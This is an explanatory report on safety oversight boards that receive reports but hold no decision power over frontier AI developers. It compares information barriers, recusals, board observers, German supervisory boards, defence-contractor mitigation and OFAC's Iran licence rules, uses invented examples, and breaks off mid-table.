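# Safety oversight boards with access to reports but no decision power

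## What is an oversight board that receives reports but cannot decide?

A report-only board has the right to receive reports about an organisation but no right to make, approve, veto or direct its operational decisions. An operational decision is a choice about a particular case, such as a contract, a training run of an AI model or the release of a finished model. The decision-maker is the organisation's managers, its board of directors or, in some matters, a regulator. A report-only board reads what the organisation sends it, questions the people who wrote it, and passes its concerns to someone with the power to act on them, which is usually called escalation.

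Companies and governments have long used such arrangements. They are relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, because those companies hold most of the evidence about their models' dangers and also decide when to release them. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) asked how an AI company could set up a board that reduces the risks from its products. They list possible jobs for the board, including advising the directors, supporting risk assessments and giving whistleblowers a contact they can trust. They treat whether the company must obey the board as a design choice.

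### Five rights an overseer may hold

Two boards that both "oversee safety" may have little in common, depending on which of five rights each holds. For example, one might read a quarterly summary, while the other can cancel a product.

| Right | What the holder may do | Applied to the release of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Receive reports and ask about them | Read the safety test results |
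| To advise | Give an opinion that the decision-maker may reject | Recommend another month of testing |
| To delay | Hold a decision back for a fixed time | Postpone the release by 30 days |
| To veto | Stop a decision | Refuse the release |
| To direct | Make the decision, or tell others how to make it | Set the release date and its conditions |

Legislators have sometimes given a body the right to be informed without any stronger right. Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* (2015), the President must keep the intelligence committees of Congress "fully and currently informed", including about significant upcoming operations, but does not need their approval to start one. The President must still tell them a great deal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence Activities*,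 the phrase means complete and timely notice, in as much detail as the committees require.

A report-only board can neither veto a decision nor delay it. Delay counts as a decision power because, when a product's value depends on timing, a thirty-day delay can have the same effect as a refusal. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a model release, so it is not a report-only body.

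It is less clear whether a report-only board may give advice. Some charters would let it give its opinion of a particular release, while stricter ones would let it state only its findings. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a finding that reaches the decision-maker before the decision works much like advice.

### Where familiar bodies stand

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large US companies, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board of directors unless the statute or the company's certificate provides otherwise. The same law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees, committees and outside experts. So even a board with full powers depends heavily on information from other people.

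A non-voting observer attends board meetings with far less authority than a director. Investors often negotiate for one instead of, or as well as, a board seat. *Rights and Obligations of Board Observers* (2019), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives the typical terms: the observer receives the board's papers and joins the discussion, but does not vote.

In *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2019), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit considered how much a nonvoting board observer differs from a director. Tibet Pharmaceuticals had sold shares to the public without disclosing that the business it controlled had defaulted on a loan. When the share price collapsed, investors sued two observers chosen by the company's investment bank, relying on a statute that covers directors and people "performing similar functions". The company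 had warned in its offering document that the observers, though unable to vote, might "significantly influence" what the board did, and the trial judge thought this arguably gave them more influence than a director with a single vote.

The appeals court disagreed. The observers could not vote, they were aligned with the bank rather than the company, and their terms would end automatically, so shareholders could not vote them out. The majority wrote that possible influence "is not a grant of power at all," since an outside analyst whom the directors respect might have just as much. Judge Cowen dissented because Congress had chosen the word "similar," which is broader than "identical." The ruling settles a point about liability under one statute, but it supplies a clear test of having no decision power, which on the majority's view depends on a person's formal powers, however persuasive that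 person may be.

Internal auditors are employees who check their own company's controls and report what they find. They can recommend changes, but managers decide whether to make them. The profession's current rulebook, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), took effect on 9 January 2025, according to the advisory firm Baker Tilly. It defines independence as freedom from conditions that impair auditors' ability to work without bias. The head of internal audit reports directly to the board of directors, which authorises that person's appointment and removal and meets them without senior management present. At least once a year, the head of audit must confirm to the board that the function is still independent, and must disclose any incident that may have compromised it. Handing over information late or restricting access to records and staff counts as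 interference by managers. A budget too small for the work also counts as a threat to independence.

A settlement monitor is an independent outsider who checks whether a company is correcting its misconduct. When US prosecutors resolve a criminal case against a company without a conviction, the agreement sometimes requires the company to accept a monitor. Courts also appoint them. Morford (2008), in *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*, set out the monitor's role for the US Justice Department. The monitor, who is not an agent of the company or the government, assesses the company and makes recommendations, and the company decides whether to adopt them. If it rejects one, either the monitor or the company should report the refusal and the company's reasons to the prosecutors, who may consider it when judging whether the company has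 kept to the agreement. For some misconduct, such as a danger to public safety or wrongdoing by senior managers, Morford favours having the monitor report directly to the government without telling the company.

Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, incorporated that guidance and tightened the limits on monitors' cost and scope. He requires the company, the monitor and the government to meet at least twice a year, partly to guard against "monitor overreach". He also tells prosecutors that a company may still be taking compliance seriously when it explains why a proposed step is unnecessary. The monitor thus has a right to be informed and to advise, and an official with real power reads the advice, whereas a boardroom observer who loses an argument usually has no such official to read theirs.

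### What a wall can block

When people in regulated businesses speak of putting up a "wall" between two groups, they may mean either an information barrier or a recusal. An information barrier is a set of rules and technical limits that stops information from passing between the groups. A recusal keeps a person from taking part in deciding a matter, whatever they may know about it.

Suppose a hospital wants a new laundry contractor, and the brother of its finance director, Maeve, owns one of the bidders. With an information barrier, Maeve cannot open the folder containing the bids, and she learns who won when everyone else does. With a recusal, she may see every price because she needs the figures for next year's budget, but she does not score the bids, speak at the meeting or lobby the purchasing manager privately.

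A breach of the barrier may also be easier to trace, because the computer's log may show that Maeve opened the folder, while the only trace of a breached recusal may be somebody's memory of a remark in a corridor. Securities firms, which must keep inside information away from people who could trade on it, rely on electronic records. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that they often tracked which employees had opened confidential electronic files and whose key cards and network accounts reached sensitive areas. Information can still get past these barriers. *Information Barriers at Broker-Dealers*, by the law firm Proskauer, summarises an SEC staff examination of 19 brokerage firms, in which one concern was the amount of contact between groups that held inside information and other groups.

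A report-only board cannot work behind an information barrier, because its purpose is to know. It needs a no-influence rule, under which members may read reports but may not use them to affect operational decisions. In effect, members are under a blanket recusal, fixed in advance for a whole class of matters, so nobody has to argue each time about whether they should step aside. This restricts them more than the loss of a vote, because they also may not use the reports to persuade the directors on operational decisions, even though the Third Circuit majority did not regard an observer's persuasion as an exercise of power.

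Sometimes the board also needs an information barrier that keeps some material from all or some of its members. Agreements with board observers offer a model. Stradley Ronon's *Board Observers* notes that these agreements may keep an observer from certain information or parts of a meeting, partly because an outsider's presence can compromise the confidentiality of the directors' discussions, including their lawyers' advice. An AI developer might withhold legal advice from its safety board for the same reason, or withhold details of how it trains its models from a member who also works with a competitor. Each exception limits what the board can see, and a company could use the exceptions to hide problems.

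### Why bar an overseer from deciding?

The law sometimes bars a person or company from taking part in a matter. US federal employees may not take part "personally and substantially" in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The US Office of Government Ethics (OGE) explains that they comply by not participating, so they can still know about the matter. US sanctions law can similarly bar a parent company from approving or financing a foreign subsidiary's deal.

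Nobody should review their own decisions. People can lack critical perspective on their own work and overlook mistakes, which the Institute of Internal Auditors calls self-review bias. Under its standards, auditors must not assess specific activities they were previously responsible for, and their objectivity is presumed impaired if they held that responsibility within the previous 12 months. A safety board that approved a model's release would have the same problem if it were later asked whether the release had been a mistake. However, a company could give a veto to one body and the later review to another, so this problem doesn't rule out oversight boards with decision power.

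When a safety board cannot decide, responsibility stays with one identifiable party. If the board shares in a release decision that goes wrong, the managers can say the board agreed, and the board can say it relied on the managers. Morford avoids this by leaving the company's officers and directors answerable for its conduct, so they are free to reject the monitor's proposals.

People may also speak more freely to a body that cannot overrule them. An engineer who expects a doubtful test result to cancel two years of colleagues' work has a reason to report it as better than it was. That reason is weaker if the reader cannot cancel anything, but it remains because the reader may tell someone who can. Game theorists have formally worked out when people will still be candid despite that risk. This is the least certain of the four reasons because it is a claim about how staff behave. Schuett and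 colleagues think that whistleblowers would trust an ethics board more than other parts of the company, but only if it is independent of management, and they warn that the role is delicate and could easily make things worse.

An organisation can ignore a board that has no power over its decisions. Schuett and colleagues concede that an ethics board usually cannot force the directors to do anything. They also describe how nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board for policing technology resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. The case is evidence against weak boards in general, but the immediate failure was the lack of consultation, and a veto would not have helped members who did not know about the plans. The settlement monitor suggests a partial solution, since a company that ignores the monitor has to explain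 itself to a prosecutor. If nobody with similar authority reads a report-only board's reports, the organisation can still ignore the board.

### A fictional developer two weeks before a release

Larkfield is an invented company that develops frontier AI models. Its next model, Wren, is due for release in two weeks. Joan Petrie, the chief executive, decides whether and when to release it. A board of seven directors can order her to wait and can replace her.

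Larkfield also has a report-only safety board of five. Denise Farrow, a former bank examiner, chairs it, and the other members are a lawyer, a biosecurity specialist and two machine-learning researchers. The board receives every safety test report and incident report on Wren and may question the staff who wrote them. It may tell the directors what it has found, but it cannot change the release date, and a no-influence rule forbids it to press Petrie or her staff for a particular outcome.

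One of the two researchers, Ilse Brandt, worked at Larkfield until eight months ago and ran the team that tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Under the internal auditors' 12-month presumption, she should not review that team's work yet. That leaves four people to review it, none of whom knows the tests as well as she does.

The first file to arrive is the cyberattack report on Wren, which records a pass. An appendix shows that the testers used a version of the model from three weeks earlier, before its final round of training. Petrie has read the summary, the directors have seen one line on a slide, and Farrow has read the appendix. She can ask the testers why they used the older version and inform the directors, but she cannot order a new test.

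## How do companies let an overseer see the business without steering it?

Securities firms, commodity funds, defence contractors, German companies and start-ups all have people who, like Denise Farrow at Larkfield, oversee a business, or part of one, that they are not allowed to run. Some arrangements let the overseer see nearly everything and rely on a rule against acting on it. Others also restrict what the overseer sees, because someone who knows about a decision may find it hard not to interfere.

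### Staff above the wall in securities firms

A large securities firm advises companies on mergers and share sales, and also trades shares for itself and its customers. Its advisers often know things that would move a share price if made public. The Practising Law Institute's *Broker-Dealer Regulation* (2024), a handbook for lawyers, divides such a firm into "private-side" groups, such as investment banking, that routinely hold inside information and "public-side" groups that do not. A 1988 US law requires firms to keep written procedures to prevent misuse of this information, and these include an information barrier between the two sides.

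Someone still has to manage the whole firm, so some firms class certain senior executives as "above the wall", which lets them receive inside information even if they also supervise traders. They may not use that information to direct trades, because insider-trading law applies to them as much as to the bankers.

A compliance team called the control room also sees both sides. Bankers report their deals to it, and if it judges that the information could matter to investors, it puts the company on a list. In a joint memo with the New York Stock Exchange, NASD (1991), then the brokers' self-regulatory body, described two kinds of list. A restricted list usually circulates throughout the firm and limits or bans trading in the companies on it. A watch list goes to few people and generally doesn't limit trading, but compliance staff look closely at who is buying and selling. The control room therefore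 has decision power when it restricts a company's shares, but only observes when it watches them. Restricting shares can also alert traders, who may guess that a deal is coming when a company suddenly appears on the list.

Sometimes the bankers need help from a research analyst on the public side. The firm then brings the analyst "over the wall" and treats them as a temporary member of the banking department. NASD told firms to record the analyst's name and department, the date, the company involved and who asked for the crossing. It also warned that the scope or form of a request can give away the secret, even if the banker doesn't explain it. A safety board's questions can also reveal what it thinks. If Farrow asks Larkfield's testers why they used an older version of Wren, they learn that she thinks the choice matters, and they may rerun the test without anyone ordering them to.

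Firms have long differed in how well they run these systems. The SEC's *Broker-Dealer Policies and Procedures Designed to Segment the Flow* (1990) drew on close reviews of 23 firms and found no two systems alike. Some had tight central control, while others did little or no review. In a 2012 report on 19 firms, SEC staff listed the executives above the wall as one of their main concerns. Proskauer notes that at some firms these executives received inside information with no record, monitoring or restrictions, and that many of them managed sales and trading. Pinedo (2012), in *Good Walls, Better Compliance*, adds that deal teams sometimes told the control room about a deal only after a significant delay. None of the firms reported a control that would catch a confidentiality agreement made by email or word of mouth, so the control room depended on bankers to disclose these agreements.

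An affiliate of the consulting firm McKinsey invested money for current and former McKinsey partners and employees. According to the SEC's *McKinsey Affiliate to Pay $18 Million for Compliance Failures* (2021), partners oversaw the affiliate's investment decisions while they were advising public companies and learning confidential information about them. The SEC penalized the affiliate for inadequate policies against misuse of that information. A regulator may therefore object to an overseer who has confidential information and helps make decisions, without first showing that the information changed any of them.

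*Protecting Firm and Client Information* (Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards, 2020) describes two other SEC cases that bear directly on how to write a no-influence rule. In one, Deutsche Bank's securities arm barred its analysts from sharing "research in process" with customers, but its definition covered research only once the analyst had a developed thesis and had definitely decided to publish. Analysts could therefore share their ideas while they were still drafting. The firm paid a $9 million penalty for this and related failures. A safety board's charter could fail in the same way if it barred members from influencing "operational decisions" but counted a release as a decision only once the chief executive had signed the form. Members could then lobby for months before the signature.

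In the other case, a broker at Wells Fargo's brokerage arm learned from a customer that a private equity firm intended to buy Burger King, and made $175,000 by trading on it. Compliance staff reviewed his trades but closed the review despite several warning signs. They also kept no records of reviews that ended in "no findings", so the brokerage could not show that it had been applying its own policy. It paid $5 million. A contact log that records only suspicious entries has the same weakness, because a month without entries could mean either that nothing suspicious happened or that nobody checked.

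### Independent account controllers

In commodity markets, some owners must supervise a trader without telling the trader what to buy. US rules limit how many contracts in a commodity such as wheat one speculator may hold. To stop people from splitting a large position among several accounts, the futures regulator (the CFTC) generally adds together the accounts one person owns or controls. That would penalise a bank that hires several outside traders who act separately, so the rules exempt accounts run by an "independent account controller".

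Suppose the limit is 1,000 contracts and a bank has two such traders, each holding 700 for the bank's clients. Together, the positions exceed the limit by 400. If both traders qualify as independent account controllers, each position counts separately and both are legal. For contracts that require physical delivery of the goods, the exemption does not cover the final period before delivery.

The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 150.1 Definitions* sets five conditions. The owner in these conditions is the bank, fund operator or other firm that the controller trades for.

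1. The owner specifically authorises the controller to control trading decisions, and does not direct the controller day to day.
2. The owner keeps only the minimum control that it needs to meet its fiduciary responsibilities and supervise the trading diligently, or to meet its other legal rights and obligations.
3. The controller trades independently of the owner and of any other controller who trades for that owner.
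4. The controller has no knowledge of the other controllers' trading decisions.
5. The controller has registered as one of several kinds of futures professional, or manages certain kinds of commodity pool.

When the owner and the controller belong to the same corporate group, section 150.4 of the same rules adds four more requirements. Each must have and enforce written procedures, including separate physical locations, that stop it from learning about the other's trades. They must also trade with separately developed systems, market those systems separately, and raise money with separate disclosure documents where the law requires them.

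None of the five basic conditions forbids the owner to see what the controller has bought. The second would be hard to meet if the owner couldn't see it, since nobody can diligently supervise trades they know nothing about. Of the designs here, this comes closest to a no-influence rule, because the owner may look but may step in only as far as its duty to supervise requires. The regulator relies on that limit between unrelated firms. Between members of the same group it also wants an information barrier, presumably because they have more reason to coordinate. A safety board whose members hold shares in the developer would be closer to the same-group case.

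A separate exemption covers someone who owns 10 percent or more of a trading company and would otherwise have to count its positions as their own. Under its terms, which a CFTC staff letter quotes and the law firm Akin Gump lists, neither side may know the other's trading decisions or share the employees who control them. Both must trade on separately developed systems and have written procedures to keep each from learning about the other's trades. Their risk management systems must not let them share trades or strategy.

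That left open how much an owner could know about its subsidiary's positions before it counted as knowing the trading decisions. While developing these rules, the CFTC explained that an owner could generally receive overall end-of-day positions, for example to check that the subsidiary was within its credit limits, provided that nobody could use them to work out the subsidiary's strategy. It treated real-time monitoring differently, because someone watching positions build up would probably be tempted to influence the next trade.

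The phrase "minimum control" is the weak point because no number defines it. If the bank cuts a controller's risk limit an hour after seeing a large wheat purchase, it may be supervising diligently or giving an order. The bank can also usually stop hiring the controller, so a controller who wants to keep the account has a reason to guess what the bank wants.

### Foreign owners of US defence contractors

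US sanctions law sometimes lets a parent company read reports that it is not allowed to act on. The rules for foreign-owned defence contractors restrict the parent more, because the government fears what the parent might learn as well as what it might order. The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* applies when a foreign interest's power over a company's management could lead to unauthorised access to classified information or harm the company's work on a classified contract.

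The remedy for foreign ownership of a contractor depends on how much power the owner has. According to the U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*, based on guidance from 2009, a resolution by the contractor's board is enough if the owner has too few votes to elect a director. If the owner is entitled to a director but does not control the company, a security control agreement applies. Full ownership or control calls for a special security agreement, a proxy agreement or a voting trust.

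Under a special security agreement, the parent appoints "inside directors" to the contractor's board, but "outside directors", whom the government approves and who have no prior ties to the parent, must outnumber them. A permanent government security committee of cleared directors and officers, which excludes the inside directors, oversees classified work. The contractor also needs a government finding before handling some of the most sensitive categories of information, although Congress has relaxed this requirement for owners from a few allied countries.

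A proxy agreement goes much further. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the foreign owner gives up most of its ownership rights to US citizens approved by the government. These proxy holders vote the shares and act as directors. Under section 117.11 of the current rules, the agreement may still require the owner's approval for a short list of fundamental changes, such as a merger, a sale of most of the company's assets, a mortgage on them, dissolution or bankruptcy. For everything else, the owner is in effect a beneficiary who receives the profits. *Mitigation Agreements*, from DCSA, the defence agency that supervises these contractors, adds that the company must be able to operate independently, both organisationally and financially. A voting trust is nearly the same, except that the owner also transfers legal title in the company to the trustees.

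The contractor limits its parent's access through two written plans. A technology control plan lists who may enter which rooms and open which files, and an electronic communications plan covers email, telephone calls and shared networks. Someone at the contractor also approves and records visits to and from the parent, and the contractor reports to DCSA every year on its compliance.

Leaks are most likely to come through ordinary business, such as the parent running the subsidiary's payroll, hosting its email or lending it an engineer. The outside directors also have two duties that can conflict. According to *How FOCI Boards Work*, a guide from ISI Defense, a firm that serves defence contractors, they owe the usual duties of a director but must also insulate the company from its owner. They can withstand pressure from the owner partly because the government can suspend the company's clearance,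 and with it the classified contracts. An AI developer that copied the outside directors without a government agency to back them would leave out the stronger part of the arrangement.

### German supervisory boards

A German stock corporation has two boards. The management board runs the company on its own responsibility, and the supervisory board oversees it. Nobody may sit on both at once.

Section 90 of the German Stock Corporation Act gives the supervisory board an unusually specific right to be informed. The management board must report on:

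- its intended business policy and planning, at least once a year, including where results have departed from earlier plans and why
- the company's profitability, at the meeting that deals with the annual accounts
- the course of business and the company's position, at least every quarter
- transactions that could matter greatly to profitability or liquidity, early enough, where possible, for the supervisory board to give its opinion first.

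The management board must also tell the supervisory board's chair about other important events. The supervisory board or any single member can ask for further reports at any time, and the answer goes to the whole supervisory board. Section 111 lets the supervisory board inspect the company's books and assets or hire experts to do so.

Section 111(4) bars the company from transferring management measures to the supervisory board. So the board cannot take over a negotiation or order a factory to close, however much it knows about either.

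It still has far more power than a report-only board. The same subsection requires the company's articles or the supervisory board itself to specify types of transaction that need the board's consent. If the supervisory board refuses, the management board can ask the shareholders to override the refusal, which takes at least three quarters of the votes cast. The supervisory board also appoints the members of the management board, for terms of up to five years, and sets their pay. It may dismiss them early only for good cause, such as a gross breach of duty, an inability to manage properly, or a shareholder vote of no confidence on grounds that are not plainly arbitrary.

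Of the five rights an overseer may hold, a German supervisory board has the rights to be informed, to advise and to veto the listed classes of transaction. The bar on managing denies it only the right to direct. Its members are under no blanket recusal, since they can use what they read to press the managers. These powers make German experience hard to transfer. A management board that reports fully every quarter is reporting to the people who decide whether it keeps its job, and Petrie might not be as forthcoming to Farrow, who has no say over Petrie's job.

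Even with those powers, the supervisory board gets most of its information from the managers it supervises. The German parliament changed this in 2021, after the payments company Wirecard collapsed in a large accounting fraud scandal. In listed companies and certain financial firms, any member of the supervisory board's audit committee may now, through the committee's chair, directly question the heads of central departments such as internal audit. The management board must be told of the inquiry without delay. A safety board that may question the testers themselves, as at Larkfield, already has a similar right.

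The supervisory board may also drift into management. A board that requires its consent for a very long list of transactions, or a chair who speaks to the chief executive every morning, can greatly influence daily business without formally managing it.

### Non-voting observers and the law

A start-up's board observer has none of the German board's powers, only the rights set out in a contract. The National Venture Capital Association's model investor agreement, a common starting point for such contracts in the United States, requires the observer to keep the board's papers confidential. It lets the company withhold material to protect trade secrets or legal advice, to avoid a conflict of interest, or if the investor is a competitor.

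Directors owe the company fiduciary duties, so they must act with care and put the company's interests ahead of their own. Observers generally owe no such duties, because the duties come with being a director. The model agreement offers optional wording that would have the observer "act in a fiduciary manner" towards the information, but this covers only how the observer handles it and doesn't oblige them to put the company's interests first. An observer can therefore argue for whatever suits the investor, within the limits of the contract.

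An observer may also stay silent. In Delaware, a director who consciously ignores clear signs of serious wrongdoing may be personally liable to the company, but an observer who reads the same board papers and says nothing usually is not. If a safety board were modeled on observers, its members could read about a dangerous test result and have no legal duty to tell anyone, so the charter would have to create that duty.

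An observer without a vote can sometimes still take on a director's legal duties. In the United Kingdom, a person whose instructions a company's directors usually follow can count as a "shadow director" and have duties as one. This depends on what happens in practice, so an observer who becomes too persuasive may qualify.

US competition authorities made a similar argument about substance in a case involving OpenAI. Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids one person to serve as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions, including for size. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI alleged that Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice president, had been a non-voting member of OpenAI's board from November 2023 until July 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission took no position on the facts in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade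 Commission* (2025), filed that January, but they told the court that a board observer "may be" a director under section 8 "in certain circumstances". They gave the example of a company that cannot lawfully put a director on a rival's board and sends an observer to the meeting instead.

The Third Circuit's contrary view in the Tibet Pharmaceuticals case is compatible with this one because the statutes have different aims. The court was deciding who should be liable to investors, whereas section 8 exists partly to stop competitors from exchanging sensitive information, which an observer can carry out of a meeting as easily as a director can. The agencies also argued that a section 8 claim does not necessarily end when the person leaves the board, because the rival may still have that information.

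The filing is an argument to a trial court and binds nobody, but commissioners of both parties supported it. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak, said he would have left out a separate argument based on the FTC Act. The law firm Cadwalader, in *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws’ Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates*, read the commission's position on observers as unanimous.

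When a safety board member works for a competitor, the harm the agencies describe can begin when the member reads the report, so a rule against influencing the company would not address their concern. The developer would have to choose someone else or withhold the competitively sensitive details.

### What the five arrangements have in common

| Overseer | What it may see | What it may not do | Decision power it keeps | Main leak |
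|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives above the wall | Inside information from the advisory side | Use it to direct trades | General management of the firm | Unrecorded conversations |
| Owner using an independent account controller | What it needs to supervise the trading | Direct trading day to day | Minimum supervisory control | Supervision that works as an order |
| Foreign parent under a proxy agreement | Mainly financial results | Run the contractor or reach classified information | Approval of a few fundamental changes | Shared services and informal contact |
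| German supervisory board | Regular reports, and any others it asks for | Manage the company | Consent to listed transactions; appointment and dismissal of managers | Dependence on managers for information |
| Non-voting observer | Most board papers and meetings | Vote | None | Persuasion, and information carried to the investor |

Of the five, only the observer has no decision power, and the law does the least to restrain the observer from persuading. None of the five is a report-only board barred from all influence, but they share several mechanisms that such a board could use.

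The most common method is to give the overseer and the business separate staff. The owner and its trading subsidiary may not share the people who control trades, and nobody sits on both boards of a German company. At Larkfield, this would mean that no member of the safety board also worked on Wren or reported to someone who did. The board would also need its own small staff, since an analyst on loan from the release team would have to return to that team afterwards.

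Account controllers in the same group use separate trading systems, and defence contractors control which networks they share with their parent companies. These measures mostly stop information from flowing, but a safety board needs information to flow in one direction, from the company to the board. Larkfield could give the board read-only access to test results. Members could open files but not comment on them or change a test's status.

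Delay and aggregation make information less useful for steering. The CFTC was less concerned about end-of-day totals than about live positions, and a foreign parent may get financial results without seeing individual contracts. These methods work badly for a safety board. A quarterly summary of Wren's tests would keep Farrow from interfering with the release, but it would probably reach her after the release and leave out the appendix. Delaying routine reports by a few days would do less harm, provided that serious test failures went to the board at once.

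A compliance gatekeeper decides what information may pass between the two sides. The control room has this role in securities firms, and the government security committee has part of it in defence contractors. At Larkfield, a gatekeeper could receive the board's questions, remove any hint of a preferred answer and pass them to the testers. But the control rooms learned of deals late when bankers did not tell them, so the board would also need a way to reach the testers directly. If the gatekeeper worked for Petrie, she could use the post to delay the questions.

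Logs of contact make a breach easier to find later. Securities firms record each wall crossing, and defence contractors record visits from the parent company. Larkfield could log the date, names and subject of every exchange between a board member and anyone working on Wren, and someone outside both groups could read the log every month. Securities firms found informal conversations too numerous to document and relied on staff to report themselves. A board of five has far fewer conversations, so Larkfield could reasonably ask its members to write down all of them.

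## How do sanctions rules let a parent company read reports it may not act on?

From January 2016 until 2018, the US Treasury let foreign subsidiaries of American companies trade with Iran. Under a written sanctions rule, their parent companies could read reports on individual deals but could not use them to influence the subsidiaries' decisions. The rule is unusually well documented because the Treasury published answers to companies' questions about how it applied in practice.

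### The ban on facilitation

US sanctions law prohibits facilitation, which means helping a foreign person with a deal that the helper could not lawfully do. Otherwise, an American company could easily avoid sanctions by asking a foreign partner to do its forbidden business. Section 560.208 of the eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012) says that no US person may "approve, finance, facilitate, or guarantee" such a deal. US persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States.

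Section 560.417 gives three examples of what a US company may not do. It may not pass an Iranian customer's order to a foreign firm because it cannot fill the order itself. It may not change an affiliate's policies for the specific purpose of helping with forbidden deals. If it normally has to approve an affiliate's contracts, it may not drop that requirement so that the affiliate can accept a particular Iranian one.

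In the last example, the company breaks the law by waiving the requirement that it approve a contract. Waiving the requirement for that one contract has much the same effect as approving it. An overseer can likewise help a project proceed by stepping aside when the project needs its approval.

*Sanctions Guidance Calms a Few Iran Business Worries* (2016), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists more ordinary kinds of facilitation, such as insuring or investing in an Iranian deal.

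### What General License H allowed

Since 2012, US law has also barred most trade with Iran by foreign companies that Americans own or control. The ban covers a company if US persons hold at least half of its equity or a majority of its board seats, or otherwise control its actions, policies or personnel decisions.

On 16 January 2016, the United States lifted many of its sanctions on Iran under the nuclear deal. The same day, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers most US sanctions, relaxed the ban on trade with Iran by foreign subsidiaries of US companies. OFAC's *General License H* let them trade with Iranian companies and the Iranian government. They still could not send American goods to Iran without separate permission, move money through US banks, or deal with Iran's military, police or anyone on OFAC's main sanctions list.

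The parent companies gained much less. The ban on facilitation still applied to all US persons, except that they could set the policies the subsidiary needed in order to trade and let it use the group's automated computer systems.

OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016) explains how far each exception went. Under question K.6, American directors and managers could take part in the initial decision to do business with Iran, and could write or change the necessary policies. They could hire lawyers to help and, under K.7, train staff in the new rules. After that, they had to stay out of the subsidiary's Iran-related operations and decisions. Under K.19, they could revise the policies more than once, as long as no revision concerned a particular Iranian deal or was meant to help one.

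The exception for computer systems applied only if they processed transactions without human intervention. K.10 describes a non-American employee in Dubai who starts a purchase order on the group's system. A server in the United States could generate the order without anyone there touching it, and American technicians could maintain and repair the system. But if an American clerk had to enter the customer's details first, the system would no longer count as automated.

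A safety board could use the same criterion. If Larkfield's computers copy every test result to Farrow's board, the board only receives information, but if a board member has to mark each result as read before the next test can start, the board is part of the testing process and can delay it.

Under K.22, a parent could receive reports detailing its subsidiary's Iranian deals, whether or not it had to disclose them to the SEC. But US persons could not "attempt to influence Iran-related business decisions" on the basis of those reports. The law firm Covington, in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes New Guidance on Iran Sanctions Relief* (2016), took this to mean that a parent was allowed "merely to receive" them.

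The parent remained liable for deals it could not control. Under K.5, it faced civil penalties if the subsidiary did something the licence did not cover, so it had a strong reason to read the reports.

### Authority over rules but not over cases

Companies were initially unsure how far a parent had to withdraw. The Wiley Rein alert describes a stricter interpretation, under which the parent had to stay out of all of the subsidiary's business, and a looser one that covered only the Iranian business. In June 2016 OFAC adopted the looser interpretation, so a parent could keep approving its subsidiary's contracts in Kuwait while staying out of those in Iran.

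The parent could thus decide that its subsidiary would sell to Iran, and on what general terms, but not whether to accept a particular order. This division between general rules and single cases is easy to defend when there are many cases. Someone who writes a rule for the next two hundred orders doesn't know who will place them, so they can't easily use the rule to favour one customer.

The division between setting general policy and deciding particular cases fails when there are few cases. If the subsidiary has only one Iranian customer, a new credit policy for Iranian customers is a decision about that customer. AI developers have this problem because they release few major models. A report-only board could help write Larkfield's general testing policy without making an operational decision. But if the board proposed a minimum of two months' testing when Wren was two weeks from release,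 the proposal would clearly be about Wren. One remedy would be to apply the board's proposals only to models that Larkfield has not begun to train.

### Why abstaining may not be enough

In questions C.16 and K.20, OFAC recommended a blanket recusal that kept American directors, managers and other employees of foreign companies out of all Iran-related matters. It advised against attending every meeting and abstaining only when an Iranian deal came up, because such abstentions could, depending on the facts, count as facilitation or as exporting a service to Iran.

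OFAC did not explain why, but an example shows one reason. Suppose a subsidiary has two American directors and three others, and approves contracts by a majority of votes cast. Two of the others support an Iranian contract and one opposes it. If both Americans vote no, the contract fails by three votes to two. If they abstain, it passes by two votes to one. If they can choose each time whether to vote no or abstain, they decide the outcome.

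Their colleagues may also learn to interpret the abstentions. If the Americans vote against deals they dislike and abstain from the rest, the others can infer from each abstention that the Americans have no objection. A blanket recusal prevents this inference because the Americans are absent whether or not they object to a deal.

The law firm Gibson Dunn (2016) drew the same conclusion from OFAC's answers. Herbert Smith Freehills, another law firm, advised companies to identify their US persons accurately before doing business with Iran. That can take work, because a manager in Milan or Dubai may hold an American passport without the company knowing. Some countries' laws also forbid an executive to withdraw from decisions. OFAC had no general solution for those cases and told companies to consult their lawyers or ask OFAC for guidance.

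A safety board can't make its silence quite as uninformative as a recused director's absence. Suppose Farrow's board must tell Larkfield's directors about any serious test failure. If they hear nothing about Wren, they will reasonably infer that the board found no serious failure. That inference is acceptable because it concerns the board's findings. But if the board also comments informally on some releases, Petrie can take its silence on the others as approval.

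### A losing contract in Dubai

Corliss Pumps is a hypothetical manufacturer in Ohio. In March 2017, while General License H is in force, the company's finance director, Dana Whitlock, opens a quarterly report from its Dubai subsidiary. The subsidiary has so far lost $400,000 on a contract to supply pumps to a dairy in Shiraz. The pumps contain no American parts. Karim Haddad, who runs the subsidiary, is not a US person, and the contract is lawful under the licence. Whitlock considers six responses.

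| Response | What OFAC's answers imply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Record the loss in the group's accounts and make any disclosure that the SEC requires | K.22 lets the parent receive reports, including for SEC disclosure | Clearly allowed |
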